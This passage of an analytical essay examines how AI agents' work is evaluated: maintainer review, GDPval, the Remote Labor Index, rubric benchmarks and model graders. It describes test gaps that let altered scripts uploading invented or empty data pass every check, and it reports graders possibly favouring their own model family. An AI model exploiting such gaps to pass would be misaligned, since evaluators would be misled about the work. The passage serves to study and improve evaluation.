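But reviewers' disagreements tend to average out over many patches, while a test that requires an unstated function name wrongly fails every patch that uses a different one. People also don't need to review every patch. Reviewing 60 test-passing patches from one model is enough to estimate the share that maintainers would merge to within about 12 percentage points. Evaluators could then use that share to correct the model's test score.

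A better objection is that a stricter standard may lower every score without changing how fast agents improve. METR thought this possible after its 2025 comparison, because the agent had made decent but incomplete progress on things like documentation and tests. If the stricter standard makes every task as hard for an agent as one six times as long, all horizons fall by a factor of six and the doubling time stays the same. But if maintainers reject 60% of test-passing patches however short the task, no agent can reach a 50% merge rate on anything. An agent's horizon as measured by the tests could then keep doubling, even though it would have no horizon by the maintainers' standard.

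METR's maintainer study doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference appeared in the Sphinx and pytest patches but not in those for scikit-learn. METR drew no conclusion about the doubling time of the horizon because the uncertainty was too large.

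Even if the 9.6 points are real, they don't show that the quality of passing patches is declining. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the problems, and the newest on about 66%. If maintainers had accepted a constant 55% of test-passing patches (the average after adjustment), the merge rate would have risen from about 17% to 36%. That is a rise of 19 points over roughly 15 months, compared with 34 for the test pass rate, so the merge rate would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly with no change in the quality of the patches that pass. METR's figures are therefore compatible with agents producing a growing amount of usable work, with maintainers accepting a fairly steady share of the patches that pass.

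In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) assessed code quality directly with software that scans for security risks and signs of poor maintainability. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and two DeepSeek models released seven months apart, on problems that both models in a pair had solved. The newer models solved more problems, but their patches were not consistently better. This also fits a constant discount, but the evidence is weak because the scans found no difference between most pairs of patches and don't measure whether a patch follows a project's conventions or would satisfy its maintainers.

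The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the current discount could be quite different. Measuring a change in the discount is also much harder than measuring its size. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two models would require maintainers to review almost 400 test-passing patches from each, assuming the two samples were independent. In METR's study, they reviewed 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

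## How do experts compare an agent's work with a professional's?

When no program can check an agent's work, evaluators can have experts compare it with a professional's. In GDPval, the best-known measure of this kind, OpenAI doesn't tell the experts which deliverable is the agent's.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these sectors, it covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40% of an occupation's work can therefore be non-digital, which GDPval does not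 test.

Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Fewer than one in ten applicants was selected. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced. There are 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI released five per occupation, or 220 in total, and the published scores come from those.

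An AI model screened each task for obvious faults, and then people reviewed it at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer checked that the task met the project's requirements. Another, from the same occupation, checked that it was representative and that a colleague could do it with the information provided. A third worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. Task writers reported how long the work takes, and reviewers corrected times that looked wrong, but these are estimates rather than timed baselines like METR's. The paper gives two different averages for the released tasks, 6.7 hours and 9.5 hours, so the average is best described only as about a working day.

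Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts from the relevant occupation compared each one with the professional's, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, or a year of full-time work.

The graders saw no labels, but the comparison wasn't completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognizes a machine's work may judge it more harshly or more leniently, and nobody knows which.

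### Scores and ties

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original 2025 results, where graders considered 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5 scored 39% and GPT-4o 12.5%. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. Human experts still do the grading in OpenAI's own evaluations, but OpenAI hasn't stated how many of them judged each deliverable in the later ones.

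These scores count a tie as a success. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 3 points if ties count as wins and by 10 points if they don't.

Counting ties also puts parity above 50%. If two professionals are equally good and graders call a tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% of the comparisons and scores 60%. Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore further below parity than it looked. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%, so it was ahead of the professionals however ties are counted.

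There is still a decent case for including ties. Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together because some tasks, such as replying to a routine email, leave little room to improve on good human work.

Results vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

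### When two experts disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement of about 71% between two experts, and about 66% between an expert and OpenAI's automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the model's work, 0 if it favors the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two verdicts. A tie and a win for either side therefore count as half agreement, so the percentages can be higher than the share of comparisons in which both graders gave the same verdict.

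This scoring makes the automatic grader look better than it is. A grader who called everything a tie without opening a file would get half credit whenever the expert picked a winner and full credit whenever the expert called a tie. If experts called ties 20% of the time, that grader would reach 60% agreement, only six points below OpenAI's automatic grader.

What does 71% agreement do to a model's score? It's easiest to see in an idealized case with no ties, where one deliverable really is better and each grader independently picks it with probability p. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

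p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

The solution is p ≈ 0.82, so each grader is right about 82% of the time. Now take a model whose work is truly better on 70% of tasks. Graders recognize this in 82% of those cases, and in 18% of the other cases they prefer the model by mistake:

0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 ≈ 0.63

The model's true win rate is 70%, but its measured win rate is 63%. Grader errors move every score toward 50%, and at this level of agreement they shrink the distance by about a third. Collecting more comparisons narrows the error bars but doesn't reduce this bias. A majority vote of three graders on each deliverable would be right about 92% of the time in this idealized case, which would raise the model's score to 67%.

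Using this formula to correct real scores would be a mistake. It implies that a model that deserved to lose every comparison would still score about 18% because of grader errors, yet GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Graders must therefore make fewer errors when one deliverable is clearly worse, and Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement for the weakest models. For today's models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, 71% agreement is probably too high an estimate.

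The two assumptions can also fail in ways that don't show up in agreement figures. Graders may share a weakness, such as a liking for attractive slides, and then they agree more often than they are right. There may also be no right answer. If one lawyer wants a two-page memo and another wants ten pages, neither has made an error, and a score of 63% means only that 63% of such verdicts favor the model. I know of no way to tell these cases apart from agreement data alone. The graders would have to debate their verdicts to see who changes their mind.

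### What parity with experts means

A model at parity on GDPval produces work that professionals like as much as another professional's, on tasks already defined for it. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. In an office, finding out what the client wants and where the data are is often a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how a model handles less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the reference files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models on GDPval also get only one attempt and can't ask questions.

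The agent's work is compared with a single human deliverable, so the result depends on how carefully the professional worked. Brand and Burnham don't know how OpenAI paid the people who created the tasks, or whether the pay gave them enough reason to make the tasks realistic. They also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

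Presentation also affects experts' judgments. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about such flaws, but the higher win rate did not come from greater professional knowledge.

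A preference also doesn't establish that the preferred work is safe to use. The paper has some data on this, because other experts went back over comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and rated how bad its work was:

| Second expert's verdict on GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but not as good | about 48% |
| Bad, unfit for use | about 26% |
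| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |

If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly 17% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including nearly 2% that were catastrophic. These estimates are probably low because they count every deliverable that won or tied as fit for use, and a deliverable can win because the other one was worse.

In the same data, about 70% of the losing deliverables were acceptable or better. If the winning ones were usable too, then more than 80% of GPT-5's work was usable, more than twice its score of 39%. The win rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a manager could use the work, and an even worse guide to how often using it would end in disaster.

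### What happens to the savings after review

GPT-5 completed the tasks 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times more cheaply. These ratios assume that nobody checks the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when an expert does:

| Way of working with GPT-5 | Speed gain | Cost gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use the output unchecked | 90× | 474× |
| Try once, review, redo the task by hand if necessary | 1.12× | 1.18× |
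| Keep trying and reviewing until the output is good enough | 1.39× | 1.63× |

The middle row is easy to reproduce. A professional needs 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 about 4.5, and a reviewer 109. GPT-5's work is good enough 39% of the time, and otherwise the expert does the whole task:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Reviewing the model's work and redoing the task take up almost all the time, so a faster model would hardly help. Because the review takes more than a quarter as long as the task, the model's work has to be good enough at least 28% of the time for this set-up to save any time. GPT-4o's work was good enough only 12.5% of the time, so the expert would have been quicker working alone.

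At GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, the same formula gives a speedup of about 1.85 times, assuming that running the model and reviewing its work take as long as they did for GPT-5. If checking each deliverable still took 109 minutes, a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times faster.

Some of the paper's assumptions make the savings look too small. An expert who gets a decent draft will usually fix it instead of starting again. If fixing took half as long as doing the task, GPT-5's speed gain would be 1.7 instead of 1.12. Reviewers also get faster with practice, and the calculation leaves out the time companies spend reviewing human work.

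Other assumptions make the savings look too large. The 109 minutes come from graders who could compare the work with the professional's deliverable, which a reviewer at work couldn't do. The formula also assumes that reviewers always recognize bad work, which is doubtful given the 71% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of severe mistakes. With one attempt and a review, GPT-5 saves about $55 per task. If nearly 2% of its deliverables are catastrophic and reviewers miss a tenth of those, the saving disappears when the average missed mistake costs about $30,000, which is more plausible for a wrong diagnosis than for a wrong price quote.

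### Replacing the experts with models

A year of expert time per model is too much for a company that wants to rate every new release, so Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 released tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, all models run in the same harness. An AI judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task and decides which is better. The judge is drawn for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

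Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Its fitting method also allows for unreliable judges, the problem in the worked case above.

In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The error bars are about 26 points either way, so these three scores are too close to rank reliably. Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model is much larger than the error bars and corresponds to winning roughly 82% of their comparisons.

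These ratings come from comparisons that include no human deliverables, so they aren't win rates against people. They could be exactly the same if every model on the list were better than the professionals or if every model were worse. Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 therefore doesn't show whether it has passed the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro reached with human graders.

Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either, because Artificial Analysis has changed both the judges and the fixed point of the scale. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and that GPT-5.2 led it with 1428. The difference between 1428 and 1866 therefore doesn't measure progress. A secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, claims that the June 2026 version placed the human experts' work at about 1000. Even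 if that is right, the current version fixes its scale by the DeepSeek model, so a rating of 1866 doesn't mean 866 points above a human expert.

### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, also has people compare an agent's work with a professional's. But freelancers had already done most of its projects for pay, and its evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned product.

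Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 550 projects from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after review. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements, games and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and half of the projects cost $200 or less. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

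An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

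The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. The six projects Manus completed were relatively cheap, together making up only 1.2% of the total value of all projects. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the deliverables contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

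The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but agreement is nearly automatic when almost everything fails. If each evaluator accepted a random 3% of the deliverables, two of them would still agree 94% of the time. When evaluators judged which of two agents did better, which is harder, they gave the same verdict 57% of the time and opposite verdicts 6% of the time. Under GDPval's half-credit rule, that is about 75% agreement, much closer to GDPval's 71%. The low automation rate is still credible, because the failures were obvious and the team audited the deliverables that evaluators had marked as successes.

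By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The sampling error is larger, since a rate of 15.8% on 240 projects has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%.

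Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had this set-up, so it doesn't explain why Fable 5 did almost twice as well. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

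### Why one suite gives 74% and the other 4%

People compare the AI's work with a professional's in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but in February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Different models held those records, but GPT-5's scores were also far apart, at 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
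| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for graders | Which deliverable is better? | Would a client accept this, and is it as good as the freelancer's? |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |

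The difference in the question experts are asked probably explains little. Both suites count work that equals the professional's as a success. Experts also found most of GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables acceptable when asked to judge that instead of which work they preferred, so asking only about acceptability would have raised GPT-5's score.

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. If anything, it rises slightly. Agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes. These results count against length as an explanation, although it is a more natural one and Brand and Burnham mention it along with the models' weakness in handling images, sound and video.

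The most likely main cause is therefore the type of work and the tools it requires. An agent can write a report with the same skills it uses to write code, but to check an animation or a floor plan it has to operate graphical software and see what is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Agents did succeed at some work outside text and code. The few successes at launch were mostly creative jobs, especially audio and image work such as separating vocals from accompaniment or making logos. The others included report writing, collecting data from the web and coding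 interactive charts, which are closer to what GDPval tests.

The choice of projects makes agents look somewhat weaker than they are. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which agents are good at. However, they also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and that omission probably helps the agents. Brand and Burnham conclude that the two suites cover far less of remote labor and GDP than their names suggest. The 74% is more relevant to an employer whose staff write reports from supplied documents, while the 4% and its rapid rise since are more relevant to a design studio.

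## Can rubrics and model graders stand in for expert judgement?

Experts who compare deliverables, as on GDPval, have to repeat the work for every new model. With a rubric, they do most of their judging once, before any agent has attempted the task, and a language model can then grade each new deliverable against it.

### Who writes the criteria?

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built the 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents* for Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert workers. The tasks cover investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project, such as an expansion plan for a wellness company, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. Their files became the 33 simulated offices in which the agents work. Each office has 166 files on average, along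 with programs such as mail, chat and a calendar, but no web search.

The professionals then wrote tasks for each setting. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate financial statement. Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average, written as short statements that a grader can mark true or false. Vidgen and colleagues included only criteria that a response must meet to complete the task. Other professionals tried 96 of the tasks from scratch, and about 10% needed minor fixes. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file. The rest require a message, so the suite tests finding and combining information much more than producing a polished document.

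Rubrics can give some criteria more weight than others. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a suite of 1,346 tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, a language model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then edit it. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria. Experts label each one essential, important or optional and give it a weight from 1 to 10. Suppose a legal memo cites the wrong statute and so fails a criterion with a weight of 10, but meets the other nine criteria, which have a weight of 5 each. It scores 45 out of 55, or 82%, which is far too high if the case depends on that statute, because the memo is then useless.

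*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives its criteria from finished work instead. It uses 1,723 real documents from 57 financial occupations in China. A language model lists the professional standards that each document follows, and those that appear in at least 60% of an occupation's documents go into its rubric. This can recover standards that nobody thinks to put in a task's instructions, such as including a section on risks in a broker's research report. But a common feature may be only a habit, and the rubric will leave out original insights because they won't appear in 60% of documents.

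Rubrics leave out qualities that are hard to put into a criterion. *Xpertbench* dropped tasks that depend on subjective preference. Wang and colleagues reject criteria like "the analysis is deep and thorough" because they give a grader nothing to verify. They prefer criteria like one that awards up to four points for listing four measures of investment risk. Two graders will usually agree on whether a report lists those measures, but a report can list all four without analyzing anything. The Remote Labor Index gave up on detailed rubrics for a similar reason.

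### How the scoring rule changes the headline

If a deliverable has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it will meet 90% of them on average, but it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An evaluator could truthfully report either number.

Vidgen and colleagues count a task as done only if the agent meets every criterion. They ran each agent eight times on each task, which allows several other scores. These are the launch results from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of those listed:

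| Model | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in eight | Passes all eight | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash's headline score could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 40%. The gap between its average mark and its pass rate is smaller than the ten-criteria example suggests. If every task had four independent criteria and the agent had a 39.5% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about 2% of the tasks. It passes 24% because some tasks are much easier than others, many have only one or two criteria, and an agent that meets one criterion often meets the others too.

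Results also tend to be the same across the eight attempts at a task. Gemini 3 Flash failed all eight attempts on 63% of the tasks, succeeded in all eight on 13%, and succeeded a little less than half the time on the remaining 23%. A law or consulting firm could benefit from one success in eight only if an expert read all eight attempts.

The way the tasks were written may also have affected the ranking. While drafting tasks, the professionals could test them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder in response. Those three models all scored about 18%, while the two leaders were not among the models available for this testing. This could help explain why Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, although Flash also used about eight times as many tokens.

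A single criterion can greatly lower the pass rate under an all-or-nothing rule. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday requests rather than professional work. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that suits a whole dinner party and name the files that support its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the required files, so at least 91% would have passed without that requirement. The user did ask for the files, so these are real failures, but they get the same mark as choosing a restaurant that is closed that evening.

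The rule can even change which model looks better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. One of their rubrics covers integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs of the experiments:

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers that meet at least 90% of them | Papers that meet all of them |
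|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 87% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 60% | 40% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the share of criteria met, level with it on the 90% rule and behind it on the strict rule. Four of Claude Opus 5.5's 15 papers passed the strict rule, compared with six of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15, so the reversal may be due to chance. The choice of rule matters much more for the overall result. None of the 135 papers met every condition, so every agent scored 0%, although GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the criteria specific to the research problems.

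All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if every criterion is indispensable, as Vidgen and colleagues intend. It wouldn't work for a rubric like FinProBench's, which lists what professionals usually do. Real human deliverables averaged 73.7 out of 100 on that rubric, so most professional work would probably fail if it had to meet every criterion.

### How accurately does a model apply a rubric?

Gemini 3 Flash produced all of the verdicts, about 125,000, used to score eight agents on APEX-Agents. For each verdict, it received the task, the agent's output and one criterion, but not the steps the agent had taken. As a check, experts independently marked 747 criteria, and the model agreed with them on 98.5%.

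This is far above the 66% agreement between OpenAI's automatic grader and experts on GDPval, mainly because the grader is answering a much narrower question. Checking whether a memo gives a certain figure is easier than deciding which of two memos is better. The experts marked 72% of the criteria as not met, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 72% of the time.

Small error rates add up when a deliverable has to meet every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that experts considered met. If those errors are independent, about 7% of fully correct deliverables with four criteria would fail, and about 17% of those with ten. The model made no such errors on the professionals' reference answers, but the criteria were written to fit those answers. Agents may phrase a correct answer in ways the rubric's writer didn't expect.

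ShellBench's grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 sampled verdicts. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so a fifth of the fails in the sample were mistaken. Under ShellBench's all-or-nothing rule, one mistaken fail fails the whole attempt. Koc and colleagues also had 40 unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

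A model grader can be consistent on individual criteria but inconsistent on overall grades. Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 papers four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 95% of the criteria specific to the research problem, compared with 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 58% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Its ratings changed less often, but the changes more often affected a criterion that decided the overall grade. Lee and colleagues therefore use GPT-6 Astra and count a criterion as met only if it is rated as met in at least three of four gradings.

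### Do model graders favor their own family, or longer answers?

A model grader may reward answers written in a style like its own, which *Xpertbench* calls self-enhancement bias. This matters because the grader is often one of the models being tested. Gemini 3 Flash came first on APEX-Agents, which it graded, and GPT-6 Astra came first on the research papers, which it also graded. This doesn't prove bias, since evaluators naturally choose strong models as graders, but the results still need checking.

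Checks on whether model graders favour their own work are reassuring so far, but limited. Vidgen and colleagues looked at 84 of the expert-marked criteria for Gemini 3 Flash's own work and found one that it had wrongly passed. That rate of 1.2% is in line with the other agents, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one percentage point, so even a small preference for its own work could have decided first place. Lee and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-6 Astra, with experts only on papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-6 Astra scores its own papers too highly.

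Wang and colleagues used four graders, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families, and recalculated the scores without graders from the same company as the agent. Any preference for a grader's own family was about a tenth the size of the differences in how strict the graders were. A stricter exclusion left only the DeepSeek and Gemini graders, and the human deliverables still came first, with an average of 74.0 instead of 73.7. Using graders from several families is probably the best simple protection against grader bias, because the score then doesn't depend on a single model.

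Graders' preference for longer answers seems to matter little on APEX-Agents. Claude Opus 4.5's final answers were about two and a half times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, yet both models scored 18.4%. This is weak evidence, because the longer answers could have been worse in other ways. The answers were also short messages, so length could have had little effect on the scores anyway.

*Xpertbench* uses an evaluation method called ShotJudge, which shows the grader examples of expert marking before it starts marking. The examples may well help a model learn how strict experts are, but they can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

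### How much of an expert's criticism does a rubric cover?

The best evidence on this question comes from Lee and colleagues' October 2026 study of open research problems. They asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and say what it would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned the answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. One edit changed the requirement for success from beating existing methods on a "vast majority" of five test functions to beating them on at least four.

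Each scientist later read three follow-up papers without knowing which agent had written them, and answered three questions. The researchers split the answers into individual criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the model grader had reached the same verdict:

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered | Covered and agreed |
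|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The rubric and grader reproduced every judgement about whether a paper had done what the scientist asked, but fewer than half of the criticisms about its quality and impact. The coverage figure in the last row is uncertain, with an interval from 52% to 100%.

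Some of the missing criticisms would be hard to turn into criteria. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story or guide the reader through its findings. In another case, the rubric did cover how seriously the paper dealt with earlier research, and the grader gave credit because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist agreed that it made these comparisons, but objected that they didn't explain why the new method took the form it did. Giving credit for something that only looks like an argument is an error to expect from a model that tends to score polished work higher, and narrow true-or-false criteria didn't prevent it.

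The perfect agreement in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The scientists who judged the papers had set the conditions themselves, so we can't tell whether a different expert would have agreed. And because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, it mainly measures how often the grader misses faults. A grader that failed every paper on everything would have matched nearly all of those criticisms. Measuring how often the grader faults good work would require asking the scientists to check the faults it reports as well.

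If a rubric's criteria are all necessary and the grader is accurate, a failing mark is more informative than a passing one. Work that misses one criterion isn't good enough, whatever its other merits, while work that meets them all may still be mediocre.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rubrics based on real documents cover more professional standards than rubrics a model writes from the task instructions alone. They took the standards from documents they had held back. In 30 conventional occupations, whose documents are common on the public internet, the two methods did about equally well, covering 90.7% and 89.2% of the standards respectively. In 27 specialized occupations, whose documents follow regulatory formats or internal conventions, the rubrics based on real documents covered 99.1%, compared with 78.0% for those written from the instructions.

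A general model can evidently describe what a research report should look like but not what a specialized regulatory filing should contain. This helps in deciding where to spend money on collecting real documents. The result shows that standards taken from one set of documents also appear in another. It doesn't establish that professionals would agree with the marks, because no independent practitioners marked the work.

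### When the score covers less than the task asks for

A rubric or test can also omit something that would have been easy to check. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, first posted in May, examined cases from three suites. In all of them, the score covers less than the work product the task requires. They propose that every benchmark report four things, shown here for a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering suite. In this task, an agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service:

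| Field | What to report | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which kind of work the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | A data file, login details and a simulated storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded copy that matches the file |
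| Evaluated result | What the score actually checks | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place |

The last two rows don't match because none of the tests compares the uploaded records with the original file. Hua and colleagues showed this by altering the reference solution in three ways. One script uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first record, and a third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding a check that compares the uploaded records with the file catches all three without changing the task.

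They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, an agent could change content that the source data determines and still pass. In one case, a script passed all 14 tests after uploading an empty table and reporting zero archived tickets, without ever contacting the customer service system. Two researchers who classified the tasks separately agreed on 21 of the 25, so the exact count is debatable, but the problem clearly affects more than one task. The audit doesn't show how often agents have exploited these gaps.

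Hua and colleagues count an unchecked requirement as an evaluation gap only if it appears in the task's materials or the benchmark's own claims. OfficeQA Pro, for example, is presented as a test of reasoning based on US Treasury documents, but its grader checks only the final number, so an agent that remembered the number from training would get full marks. Asking for the source tables and intermediate figures would close this gap.

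In their GDPval case, the agent has to design a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants. The instructions say that the tool must work for all types of applicant, but the published rubric doesn't check this. Experts who compare whole deliverables might notice if the tool fell short. In a real grants office, someone would also have to approve the tool and file it. OpenAI neither asked for that nor claimed to test it, so the score is still a valid measure of the deliverable, but it isn't enough to show that an agent could manage grants.

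## Does success on timed software tasks carry over to other work?

METR measures time horizon on software tasks, but people mostly cite it as evidence about AI in general. This assumes both that an agent with a longer horizon on METR's suite is better at software work, and that an agent that is better at software work is also better at other work, such as market analysis, contract law or running a department. The second assumption can fail completely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) remarks that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years, yet these engines are useless for anything but chess.

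Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for checking such inferences. The questions apply to any measure that puts an AI's ability on an outside scale, such as human time or price. Nguyen and Fithian call each task's value on that scale its annotation.

| Question | An example of how the answer could be no |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent real ones? | Agents do well on tidy tasks and badly on ordinary ones |
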